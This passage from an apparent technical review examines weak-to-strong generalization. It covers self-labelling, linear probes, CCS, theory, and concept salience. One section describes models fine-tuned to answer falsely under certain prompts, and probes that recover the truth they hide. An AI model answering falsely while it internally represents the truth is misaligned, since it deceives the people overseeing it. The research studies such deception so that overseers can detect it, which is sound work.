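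On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy to within a point of what correct labels achieved. On GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, to 61%, and adding more did not help. Correct labels raised it to about 68%. The examples may help by showing the model what the questions look like and that the answer should be "true" or "false". Half of the labels were "true", which could also discourage the model from giving the same answer every time.

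Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping to close the rest of the gap. The model first answered a batch of questions zero-shot. It then labeled a second batch, using eight of its first answers, half "true" and half "false", as examples. Up to 128 answers from the second batch went into the prompt for the final test. Between rounds, the researchers also removed contradictions by keeping the model's most confident answer to each problem and changing any label that conflicted with it.

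This closed 83% to 100% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning with a version of the method closed 91% to 99%. On GSM8K and Alpaca, even fine-tuning on zero-shot answers was almost enough, provided the researchers removed the contradictions first.

Bootstrapping also needs much less compute. Each step of ICM's search has to recompute the probability of every label assigned so far, so the total compute grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 runs of the model, which took hours on four high-end chips for the larger Llama model. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two methods produce labels of similar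 accuracy, but it relies on published figures for ICM. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM's public code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the batch finished. ICM's original researchers confirmed that the settings were correct, and other people reported similar problems.

They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA experiments. The code for removing contradictions grouped the answers to each question by whether they were actually true. If one answer in a group was obviously false to the model, all the others in the group got the right label too. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same grouping to make their results comparable. Both sets of TruthfulQA scores are therefore probably too high. The leak is unlikely to explain all of the results, since Wen and colleagues found that ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without any consistency rules.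 But the GSM8K and Alpaca results are better evidence that self-labelling works.

### When a prompt fails

With zero-shot prompting, Llama scored 48% at judging grade-school mathematics, where guessing scores 50%. The same model reached 77% after training on labels it had produced itself. The only outside inputs were the questions and a rule about contradictions, so the ability must have been largely there already. A student that scores low when prompted and higher after weak training therefore didn't necessarily learn the ability from the labels.

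A trivial flaw in the prompt can lower a model's accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the prompts in the ICM experiments ended with a space. Llama models usually treat the space before a word as part of that word, so in their training text a separate space mostly comes before a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space at the end, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and improved accuracy with randomly labelled examples more.

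The best kind of prompt varies by task. Examples with random labels helped on the three main tasks, but on a fourth, guessing the gender of a blog's author, they made the model significantly worse than no examples. One round of bootstrapping was then enough to match the performance of correct labels. Trying several prompts and using the best result as the baseline is safer, but choosing the best one requires some correct answers, which a real supervisor might not have.

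A high prompted score is easier to interpret, at least when the prompt contains no correct labels. But it applies only to the task and data tested, and most of these datasets are unusually convenient. Canavan and colleagues built harder ones. In some, nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, as in a search for rare malicious commands among harmless ones. Others mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer, or added a distracting feature unrelated to truth. Every existing method they tried did significantly worse on these datasets than on ordinary ones. Bootstrapping could fail, for example, if every command in the training set is harmless but the prompt must contain equal numbers of each label, because half of the prompt's examples would then be mislabeled.

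The results also depend on the amount of training data. The experiments above used about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 for GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by roughly 10 points. Self-labelling mostly did not improve, and in some runs accuracy fell to between 50% and 55%. They suggest that larger runs teach the model something new as well as eliciting abilities it already has.

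That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. A model trained on more self-generated labels may just copy their mistakes more faithfully, and extra correct labels could still be eliciting an ability that is slow to emerge. If Shrivastava and colleagues are right, the strong ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment depends on the size of the training set. A student whose existing knowledge was fully elicited, but that learned nothing new, would then have a PGR below 1 against a ceiling set with 30,000 correct labels.

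## Linear probes trained on weak labels

Prompting tests a student without changing it, but a poor result may only mean that the prompt was bad. A linear probe avoids this problem. It is a small classifier trained on the student's internal activations while the student's weights stay frozen. If a probe trained on weak labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor, the labels can't have given the student any new features, because the student didn't change.

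### Training a probe on a frozen model

A researcher runs each question through the student once and records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. This gives a list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(yes) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only *w* and *b* to fit the labels. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe on one layer has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while the model has eight billion.

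The probe still learns the direction *w* from the labels. Thousands of activations can be combined in countless ways, and nothing in the frozen model marks which combination answers the researcher's question. The model may never compute the right combination itself. Li and Cai's student models, for example, had fixed features and weights learned entirely from the supervisors. A successful probe therefore shows that the model had the necessary features before the weak labels were introduced, though it may not have combined them.

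Burns and colleagues repeated their experiment with linear probes on some of the language tasks. They froze both models, so the supervisor was a probe on a small model and the student was a probe on a larger one. The results followed the same trends as full fine-tuning, although fine-tuning gave higher accuracy. Because the trends were so similar, the researchers used probes to test ideas quickly, and the confidence loss first showed promise in these tests.

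This is some of the paper's most direct evidence for elicitation, since these students could gain only by making better use of features from pretraining. The larger gains from full fine-tuning may have a different cause.

### What weak fine-tuning does to the features

Burns and colleagues also compared five ways of training the student, averaged over a subset of the language tasks. They give figures for three of them:

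| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

The other two used only weak labels, one to train a probe and one for fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues plot those results without stating the numbers, but each method did worse than it did with correct labels.

The 10-point difference between the first and last rows suggests that the student's final activations did not represent most of these tasks in a fully linear way. Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of that difference. The probe in the second step was trained on the correct answers, and its 78% accuracy was noticeably higher than that of ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning. So after training on flawed labels, the student's activations contained more information about the correct answers than its own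 answers showed.

One explanation is that the student already represented the right concept nonlinearly, and weak training made it readable by a linear probe. Another is that weak training built the concept, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a student represents whether a review uses positive words and whether it is sarcastic. The reviewer likes the product if the words are positive and sincere, or negative and sarcastic. If all four combinations are equally common, no linear probe on those two features can score above 75%, because it must get at least one combination wrong. Fine-tuning could add a feature that combines the two, and a probe could then score 100%. The student had all the information beforehand but may never have combined it, which is the same problem as with *f*(*g*(*x*)).

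The concept might also have been linearly represented in an earlier layer before weak training. Burns and colleagues looked only at the final activations, so weak training may just have preserved the concept through to the final layer. Probing every layer before fine-tuning would test this.

A control with uninformative labels would show how much the content of the weak labels mattered. The researcher would fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on random labels, or on an unrelated property such as question length, and then train the same probe on correct answers. If the probe still reached about 78%, the weak labels would have contributed nothing specific to the task. If it stayed near 72%, their content must have mattered, because training on these inputs alone would not explain the rise to 78%.

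The weak labels might only have indicated which existing feature to make more prominent. Varying the number of labels would help test this, since making a feature more prominent should take fewer labels than building one. Training on random labels could also damage the student's features if it memorized them, so labels for an unrelated property would make a fairer comparison. Burns and colleagues report no such control, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one since.

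### How errors average out

A probe can be more accurate than its labels because random errors cancel. Suppose one activation is +*s* when the correct answer is yes and −*s* when it is no. Another 1,000 activations are unrelated to the answer and vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The supervisor is right 60% of the time, and its errors are random.

A simple way to set each weight is to multiply the activation by the label, +1 or −1, and average over all *n* training examples. For the useful activation, 60% of the products are +*s* and 40% are −*s*, so its weight comes to about 0.2*s*. For each of the others, the products cancel except for a random remainder of about 1/√*n*. More labels shrink the remainders but leave the useful weight where it was. The probe's accuracy on new questions is then about

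Φ(0.2*s*² / √(1,000/*n*))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. These are the results for two strengths of the useful activation:

| Weak labels | *s* = 1 | *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 74% | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 98% | nearly 100% |

The probe does worse than its supervisor when the feature is faint and there are few labels, but it can reach 96% accuracy on a strong feature with 1,000 labels from a supervisor that is wrong 40% of the time.

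This works only if the errors don't correlate with another strong feature. Suppose a second activation, just as strong, tracks whether a review is long, and length is unrelated to the truth. A supervisor that labels by length 80% of the time and gives the correct answer otherwise is also right 60% of the time. But the probe would give length four times as much weight as the truth, and with plenty of labels it would score 50%.

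Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of error with probes on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The weak supervisors were probes given only some of a model's features, while the student probe had all of them and could therefore copy any supervisor exactly. After training on 13,000 of a supervisor's labels, the student was not substantially more accurate than the supervisor and made many of the same mistakes. The researchers then randomly flipped correct labels to produce the same error rate, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

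### Benign overfitting

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student can sometimes outperform its supervisor even when it can copy every mistake. Their student is a linear classifier that has more features than training examples and fits all its weak labels, including the wrong ones. This overfitting is benign if the classifier fits the mistakes using many faint features, each of which barely affects its predictions on new examples.

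In their model, the supervisor trains on *n* correct labels and then labels *n*^*u* new examples, where *u* is greater than 1. The student has *n*^*p* features. Of these, *n*^*r* are stronger than the rest, and the truth depends on one of the strong ones. A larger *q* makes the strong features stand out less. The supervisor has a subset of the same features, with its own values of *p*, *q* and *r*, and its strong features stand out less than the student's. As *n* grows, the student's error falls to zero if

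*u* > *q*_weak + *r*_weak − min(1 − *r*, *p* + 1 − 2(*q* + *r*))

and its accuracy falls to chance if *u* is below that threshold.

For example, suppose the student has *p* = 1.8, *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, and the supervisor has *p* = 1.5, *q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.5. The threshold is then 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. The supervisor's accuracy tends towards 50%, but the student's tends towards 100% if the number of weak labels grows faster than *n*^1.2. With *n* = 1,000, that would be about 4,000 labels, ignoring constants. The theorem covers values of *u* up to 1.3 in this example.

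The student succeeds because its features are better than its supervisor's. If the two had the same features, labels from a supervisor performing at chance could not help the student. This fits the elicitation hypothesis, because something before weak training must have made the right feature stand out. But the labels are also necessary, because with *n* = 1,000 the student in the example has about 32 strong features, and only the labels indicate which of them matters.

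*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* likewise attributes the student's advantage to better representations, and finds that the gain grows as the student disagrees more with its supervisor. Disagreement is convenient to measure because it doesn't require correct answers, but on its own it could also mean that the student has added mistakes.

Wu and Sahai's result seems to conflict with the SciQ experiment, where a student that could copy its supervisor did so. The number of labels may explain the difference. Wu and Sahai expect students to start imitating their supervisors once the weak labels far outnumber the features, though they do not prove it. A layer of a mid-sized language model typically has a few thousand activations, so the 13,000 labels in the SciQ experiment may have been enough to cause imitation.

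The theory also idealizes the features by assuming they follow a normal distribution, and it requires the truth to line up with one of the strong features. Wu and Sahai say this alignment is rare in practice, so they expect real students to improve without reaching perfect accuracy.

### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with a small Qwen1.5 model as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. The fine-tuned student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

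The group then used the same weak labels to train two kinds of probe on the frozen Llama model. One was a linear probe, and the other predicted from the labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. Both occasionally beat the fine-tuned student but did badly on many datasets. Changing the layer or the settings did not clearly improve them. The group also tried using the probes to drop suspicious labels before fine-tuning, or to replace all the labels with the probes' predictions, but neither worked as well as ordinary weak-to-strong training.

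These results look worse than those of Burns and colleagues, but the comparison was harder because EleutherAI's supervisor was a fine-tuned model, while Burns and colleagues compared probes with supervisors that were also probes. A probe can have a low PGR against a fine-tuned supervisor even when it is trained on perfect labels. In the earlier comparison, probes trained on correct answers averaged 72% and fine-tuned models 82%. Against a supervisor at 70%, such a probe would have a PGR of (72 − 70) / (82 − 70), or about 0.17. EleutherAI does not report results for probes trained on correct labels, so it is unclear whether the weak labels misled its probes or the student did not represent the tasks linearly.

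EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but its experiments can't establish that. Several alternative methods failed, which is some evidence that little was left to elicit, though those methods may just have been poor.

### Models trained to give false answers

Probes are easier to judge on a model whose knowledge differs from its answers in a known way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 such models. Each answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made a particular kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the model accepts a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit is one too high.

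The researchers trained probes on correct labels in Alice's prompts and tested them in Bob's, where the models gave false answers. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in score between untruthful and truthful prompts. When they trained it only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it still recovered 75%, with a score of 0.79. So a model can represent the right answer in a form that a linear probe can read, even when its output is false.

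Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, while some probes on later layers tracked the model's false answers instead. This makes it more plausible that Burns and colleagues' 72%, which came from the final layer, understates what the untuned student represented linearly.

These probes learned from correct labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe can overcome a supervisor's errors. In the reverse test, which is closer to that problem, the researchers trained probes on Bob's false labels and then applied them to Alice's prompts, where the model's output was correct. The probes did not follow that output. Freezing the model preserves its features, but a probe can still learn to use the wrong one.

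As with the password-locked models, fine-tuning on the correct answers may have made this knowledge easier to elicit than it would be in a model that was only pretrained.

Mallen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt introduced in 2022. CCS trains a probe without labels. It uses pairs of inputs that are identical except that one gives the answer as true and the other as false. If the probe assigns them probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ of being correct, its loss is

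(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. ICM's rule about contradictions uses a similar idea, but applies it to the labels instead of the activations. Swapping true and false doesn't change a CCS probe's loss, so researchers still need a few labels to tell whether a high output means true or false.

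CCS rarely switched to the models' false answers, but it was less accurate than the best supervised probe. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. Because CCS needs no labels, training it on all the questions, including the hard ones, should in principle have helped, but its recovery fell to 15%.

### From easy questions to hard ones

People who can't label hard questions reliably may still be able to label easy ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave models correct answers to easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions covered school and college science, general-knowledge trivia and mathematics. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including grade level and number of reasoning steps. They compared linear probes, QLoRA (a version of LoRA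 that needs less memory), and prompts with eight or ten worked examples.

Their score resembles PGR, but it starts from the student's own zero-shot accuracy:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − zero-shot) / (hard − zero-shot)

Here "easy" and "hard" are the model's accuracies on hard questions after training on easy and hard questions, respectively. The measure excludes what the model could already do from a prompt. It was usually between 70% and 100%, and Hase and colleagues report that this held across all the training methods.

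Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge that applies at every level of difficulty. Their results support this, because different methods perform similarly. Prompting with ten examples and training a probe both leave the model unchanged, while QLoRA fine-tunes it, so the similar results probably owe more to pretraining than to anything the training added. However, reporting the percentage of the gap recovered can make small gains look large. If a model scores 50% zero-shot, 53% after training on easy examples and 54% after training on hard ones, the easy examples have recovered 75% of the gap with a gain of three points.

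In chess, Burns and colleagues found a limit to this kind of generalization. Models fine-tuned on easy puzzles also improved on somewhat harder ones, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Hase and colleagues also saw signs of a decline when the difference in difficulty between training and test problems was large enough.

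Both studies show how far correct labels on easy questions generalize, but a weak supervisor makes mistakes on the training questions too.

### Information the model may not use

A probe can succeed by reading information the model never uses. A linear classifier that counts words can often tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one without a language model. If a probe on a language model does the same, pretraining may have contributed very little. A probe on a network with random weights would provide a baseline. Probes on checkpoints, copies of the model saved during pretraining, can show when the information became readable.

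Researchers also use control tasks to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning. They might give every word in a vocabulary an arbitrary label, train a probe to predict those labels, and test it on new sentences containing the same words. The labels have no meaning, so a high score must come from memorization. Weak-to-strong experiments test probes more strictly in this respect, because memorizing arbitrary labels does not help with new questions.

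A modest score is more likely to arise by chance than a high one. Mallen and colleagues generated ten million probes with random weights and used labels only to decide which direction meant "true". Probes that separated true from false reasonably well were fairly common. A probe trained on weak labels should clearly beat this baseline before it counts as evidence that the model represents the concept.

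Causal interventions test more directly whether a model uses a feature. Mallen and colleagues took the direction that a probe had found, reversed the activations along it and let the model carry on:

*h*′ = *h* − 2((*h* − *μ*) · *w*)*w*

Here *μ* is the average activation and *w* has length 1. An activation 3 units above average in the probe's direction ends up 3 units below, and the rest of the activation stays the same. If the model relies on that direction, its answers should change.

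Directions found by comparing the average activations of true and false items affected the answers much more than those found by logistic regression. Yet on the hard questions in Bob's prompts, the two methods recovered almost the same share of the gap, 69% and 68%. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much the model depends on the directions they use. The effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes generalized best. This might mean the model makes little use of those directions, but Mallen and colleagues note that reversing an activation also pushes the model into states it doesn't normally enter, which could disrupt its answers in other ways.

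*MechELK* (2026) looks for activations that seem to carry latent knowledge, uses causal interventions to separate real knowledge from coincidental correlations, and then adjusts the activations to bring the knowledge out. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. It also says CCS struggles with complex multi-step reasoning.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) surveys other recent methods that replace the probe with a decoder trained to interpret the activations. A decoder can extract more information than a linear probe, but it can also compute more of the answer itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model had already computed the answer.

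The objection is more serious for the elicitation hypothesis than for practical supervision, where an accurate probe is useful whether or not the model relies on the same feature. If the student never used the feature, the probe has put that feature to a new use, which is partly learning. Applying the same intervention to a probe trained on weak labels would help settle this by showing whether the direction the probe found also affects the student's answers to an ordinary prompt.

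## Salience: what makes a concept easy to elicit

Salience is how readily training or prompting picks out a concept in a model's representations, compared with rival concepts. A student can represent a concept that training never picks out, because another concept fits the labels equally well and is easier to reach. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak-to-strong training may be feasible when the concept people want is salient to the student. They propose several signs of salience but leave finding a good definition as an open question.

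### Two concepts in the same activations

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a search for one concept a model represents can find a different one instead. They gave language models film reviews and used several methods, including CCS, to search the activations for a true–false distinction without labels. On ordinary prompts, these methods did well at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Two of the methods and many of the CCS probes now separated Banana from Shed.

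The model still represented the reviews. When the researchers plotted the activations along their three main directions of variation, the prompts split clearly by the added word and less clearly by whether the review was positive.

Suppose each review has either Banana or Shed added to it. One activation is +3 for Banana and −3 for Shed, and another is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. A probe trained on correct labels can classify every review correctly using only the second activation. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses no labels, finds the direction along which the activations vary most. The first activation has a variance of 9 and the second has a variance of 1, so PCA finds the direction that separates Banana from Shed.

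CCS can have this problem too, although it was meant to avoid it. It looks for a direction on which a statement and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this condition. For example, a probe could output 1 and 0 for the two halves of a pair when the prompt ends in "Banana", and 0 and 1 when it ends in "Shed". The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the CCS loss is zero, its minimum. The loss therefore doesn't favor truth over the prompt's last word, and which concept the probe learns depends on which one training reaches first.

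A more realistic rival had the same effect. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt described Alice only in general terms. One of the researchers explained in a talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, that this Alice is an anti-capitalist who always answers incorrectly about companies and correctly about everything else. Nearly half of the CCS probes learned her answers. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so neither concept was clearly more salient.

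Labels help because they are evidence about which concept people want, but salience still affects the result. In the earlier example of a supervisor that mostly labels reviews by their length, 90% of the labels match length and 60% match the truth. If the two activations are equally strong, the probe follows length. If we set each weight by averaging, as before, a concept's influence on the answer is the square of its activation strength multiplied by its net agreement with the labels (the share that match minus the share that don't). If the activation for truth is three times as strong as the one for length, truth's influence is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 and length's is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The probe then follows the truth whenever the two conflict, even though length fits the labels better.

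In this example, the salient concept keeps this advantage only if training stops early enough. If training continues until the probe fits the labels as closely as it can, a large weight makes up for the faint activation of length, and the probe follows length again.

### Ways of measuring salience

Researchers have used at least five measures:

| Measure | Sign that a concept is salient | Main weakness |
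|---|---|---|
| Linear separability | A probe trained on correct labels is accurate | Ignores rival concepts |
| Prompt accuracy | The model does the task from an instruction or a few examples | Depends on the wording |
| Examples needed | Fine-tuning works with few labels | Depends on the training method |
| Change to the model | Fine-tuning barely alters the weights | Has no agreed unit |
| Prominence | Methods without labels find the concept | Depends on the other concepts in the dataset |

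Burns and colleagues call linear separability "one possible measure" of salience, and use it when they compare probes before and after weak fine-tuning. They also suggest that eliciting a salient concept shouldn't require changing the model too much, but they don't say how to measure the change. One could count the trained parameters, as in the experiments that tuned only 10 to 100 of them, or measure how far all the weights moved.

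Only prominence depends directly on how a concept compares with competing concepts. In the simplified Banana example, PCA misses the review's sentiment even though the sentiment is perfectly separable.

Prompt accuracy and prominence can also differ in the opposite direction. On grade-school mathematics, the Llama model that Wen and colleagues prompted did no better than guessing, but the labels it generated were almost as good for training as the correct ones. Correctness is therefore salient to this model when measured by prominence but not by prompt accuracy.

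Counting the examples needed to elicit a concept seems a more objective way to measure its salience. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned models of different sizes on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Even 1,024 correctly labelled examples did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

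This comparison doesn't isolate salience. The Llama models had a new output layer with random weights, so they had to learn from the examples which output meant "yes". GPT-4o-mini kept its original output layer, so it didn't need to learn this. It had also been trained further after pretraining, which may have made exam questions especially easy for it. Mallen and Belrose see only weak evidence that larger models need fewer examples.

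### Preparing a reward model

In 2023, Burns and colleagues used the idea of salience to improve their worst results, which came from reward modelling, or predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. Students trained on a weak supervisor's preferences usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

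The researchers then added a step called generative fine-tuning before the weak training. Each item in their dataset contained a conversation and at least two possible responses. They trained the student to predict the text of every conversation and response, without showing it which responses people had preferred. The idea came partly from Radford and colleagues (2017), who found that a language model trained on online reviews represented sentiment saliently. Training on many chatbot conversations might likewise make response quality more salient.

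Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved models trained on correct preference labels, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra step. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling model 70%, PGR is 10%. If the extra step raises the student to 63% and the ceiling model to 72%, PGR is 3/12, or 25%. Measured against the old ceiling, it would be 3/10, or 30%, but some of the apparent gain would exist only because the ceiling model hadn't had the extra step.

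The researchers also tried stopping the weak training at the best moment according to ground-truth labels, which they describe as cheating because a real supervisor would not have those labels. This alone typically added about 5 points, and the two changes together brought PGR to about 30–40%.

The text for the extra step included the responses people had ranked worst, so in principle it did not reveal their preferences. But Burns and colleagues acknowledge another leak. Some responses could have come from humans or from models stronger than the student, and learning to predict them may have taught the student what good responses look like. The adjusted ceiling does not remove this problem, because the student may still have received information that its weak supervisor could not have provided. The researchers compare the leak to pretraining leakage and suggest collecting responses only from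 weaker models, but they left that for later work.

We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from making an existing concept more salient. Tuning another copy of the student on responses from weaker models would help us find out. If PGR rose by as much, stronger responses did not cause the original gain.

### Two examples before every question

A simpler aid is to put a few worked examples in front of each question during fine-tuning. Mallen and Belrose tested this with Llama 3 8B as the student and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as the supervisor. They assigned labels a notional price, $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one, and looked for the best way to spend a given budget. In one version of the training, two weakly labelled examples came before every question. These are the average accuracies on three datasets of yes-or-no questions, using the best mix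 of labels for each budget:

| Budget | Weak labels in the mix | Fine-tuning alone | With two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

At $65, the student had about 650 labels, all weak, so this was ordinary weak-to-strong training. The 5-point gain is larger than the typical variation between runs, which was 1 to 3 points for most of these figures. At $17, the typical variation was 7 points for the prompted version, so the 3-point gain there is little evidence of an effect.

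Label quality mattered a great deal in fine-tuning but hardly at all in the prompt. Two yes-or-no labels contain at most two bits, so the prompt examples probably did not help by supplying answers. Mallen and Belrose think the examples made the task more salient in the student's activations. If so, the benefit should shrink as the number of fine-tuning labels grows, because enough labels should identify the task without help. The gains are smaller at the larger budgets, though they don't fall steadily.

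Without fine-tuning, worked examples never raised average accuracy above 58%. Judged by prompt accuracy, these tasks were barely salient, yet the same kind of prompt made fine-tuning more efficient. The difference may come from how the researchers read the answers. Prompting relied on the model's own choice between "0" and "1" as the next word. Fine-tuning added a new output layer, which could learn to use information in the activations that the model's choice had not reflected.

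Mallen and Belrose interpret their results as elicitation. Fine-tuning on a few dozen or a few hundred questions often improved answers to questions on unrelated subjects, and they think the best explanation is that the pretrained weights already roughly encode the correct answers. Their evidence resembles the test in which models were retrained on unrelated facts, and it has the same weakness with tasks that depend on a shared skill, such as judging which ending best fits a story.

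### A theory of weak training and features

Awano and Suzuki provide a mathematical account of how weak training could make a concept more salient. Their full model has several tasks instead of one, and the true reward for an input *x* in *d* dimensions is the sum of the contributions from all *K* of them:

r\*(x) = Σₖ rₖ\*(θₖ · x)

Here θₖ is the direction that matters for task *k*. The student is a two-layer network. Each neuron in the first layer has a direction, *w*, and its output depends on how far the input lies along *w*. The second layer combines these outputs into a score.

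Pretraining has sorted the student's neurons into groups, one for each task, and has narrowed each task's direction down to a subspace of *s* dimensions. The neurons for the target task start near this subspace but point in random directions within it. A neuron's alignment with the target direction, θ · *w*, measures how well it captures the concept. The alignment is 1 if the two directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. A random direction in *s* dimensions typically has an alignment of about 1/√*s*, or 0.09 when *s* is 128.

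The supervisor is a small network that has already learned the target task. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The student generates an input, which almost always lies in the target task's subspace.
2. The supervisor scores it.
3. The algorithm limits the score to a small range and transforms it with the function *z*·e^*z*.
4. Every neuron in the student's first layer turns slightly, by an amount that depends on the transformed score and on how the neuron responds to the input.

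The transformation matters most at the start. It makes the average push on a target neuron proportional to the neuron's current alignment, so alignment grows by a roughly fixed percentage per step. In the kind of task the paper simulates, training on the untransformed rewards gives a push proportional to the cube of the alignment. At an alignment of 0.09, the cube is only about 0.0007, so the neuron would hardly move.

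Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the target neurons end up closely aligned with the right direction. They also prove that the neurons for other tasks keep most of their original alignment, because nearly all the inputs lie in the target task's subspace. The guarantee requires each of the other tasks to have many more neurons than the target task, a much smaller weight in the reward, or some combination of the two.

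They checked the theory in a simulation with *d* = 1,024, *s* = 128 and two tasks with related directions. The student had 64 neurons for the target task and 512 for the other. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, the target neurons that had started with enough alignment and had outputs with suitable signs reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target task's direction. The neurons for the other task kept an alignment of about 1.0 with that task's direction.

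For comparison, they trained the same student on direct rewards for the target task, with inputs from all 1,024 dimensions. After 20 million steps, the target neurons had not converged. Many of the other task's neurons had turned towards the target direction, with an alignment of about 0.8, so the student was losing a feature it had before.

The two runs differed in their labels, in where the inputs came from, and in whether the algorithm transformed the scores, so this comparison doesn't show that weak labels preserve knowledge better than correct ones. Awano and Suzuki attribute the advantage to the whole procedure. Correct labels might do just as well with the same inputs and transformation.

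The theorem also doesn't show that the student becomes better than its supervisor at the supervisor's own task. The student's final alignment error can't fall below a limit set partly by the supervisor's errors. In this theory, the student surpasses the supervisor because it learns the target direction and keeps its other abilities, which the specialized supervisor never had. PGR measures only accuracy on the target task, so it would miss this advantage.

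The result depends on several strong assumptions. Pretraining must already have found the right subspace and sorted the neurons by task. The share of inputs from outside the target subspace must shrink faster than 1/√*s* as *s* grows. The target task's reward must be an even function, with the same value at equal distances on either side of zero. This rules out a reward that rises steadily along the target direction, which is how we would usually picture the quality of a response. The proof covers the directions of the first-layer neurons but not the training of the second layer, so it does not establish that the student's final scores are accurate.

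Awano and Suzuki also use their model to interpret generative fine-tuning. Training on relevant text could concentrate the student's inputs in the target task's subspace, which would allow better alignment. But it might pull other neurons towards that subspace and make the student forget more.

Their simulation shows why the size of the change to a model is an awkward measure of salience. A neuron whose alignment goes from 0.09 to 0.95 turns by at least 67 degrees, while the 512 neurons for the other task hardly move. The change is therefore large when measured on the target neurons but much smaller when averaged over the whole network.

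### When a rival is more salient

Wen and colleagues built a task on which they expected self-labelling to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, filtered them so that only one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the "correct" answer. They told Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better, and its self-generated labels were no more accurate than random guessing.

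The word "sun" appears in the text, so the model almost certainly represents whether a poem contains it. Wen and colleagues say the concept is not salient because it is unrelated to the model's idea of a good poem. But the task would presumably have been easy if the instructions had asked which poem mentions the sun. Salience therefore depends on the prompt and the data as well as the model. In this experiment, neither the prompt nor the data indicated what the researchers wanted, so no method could have discovered it without labels.

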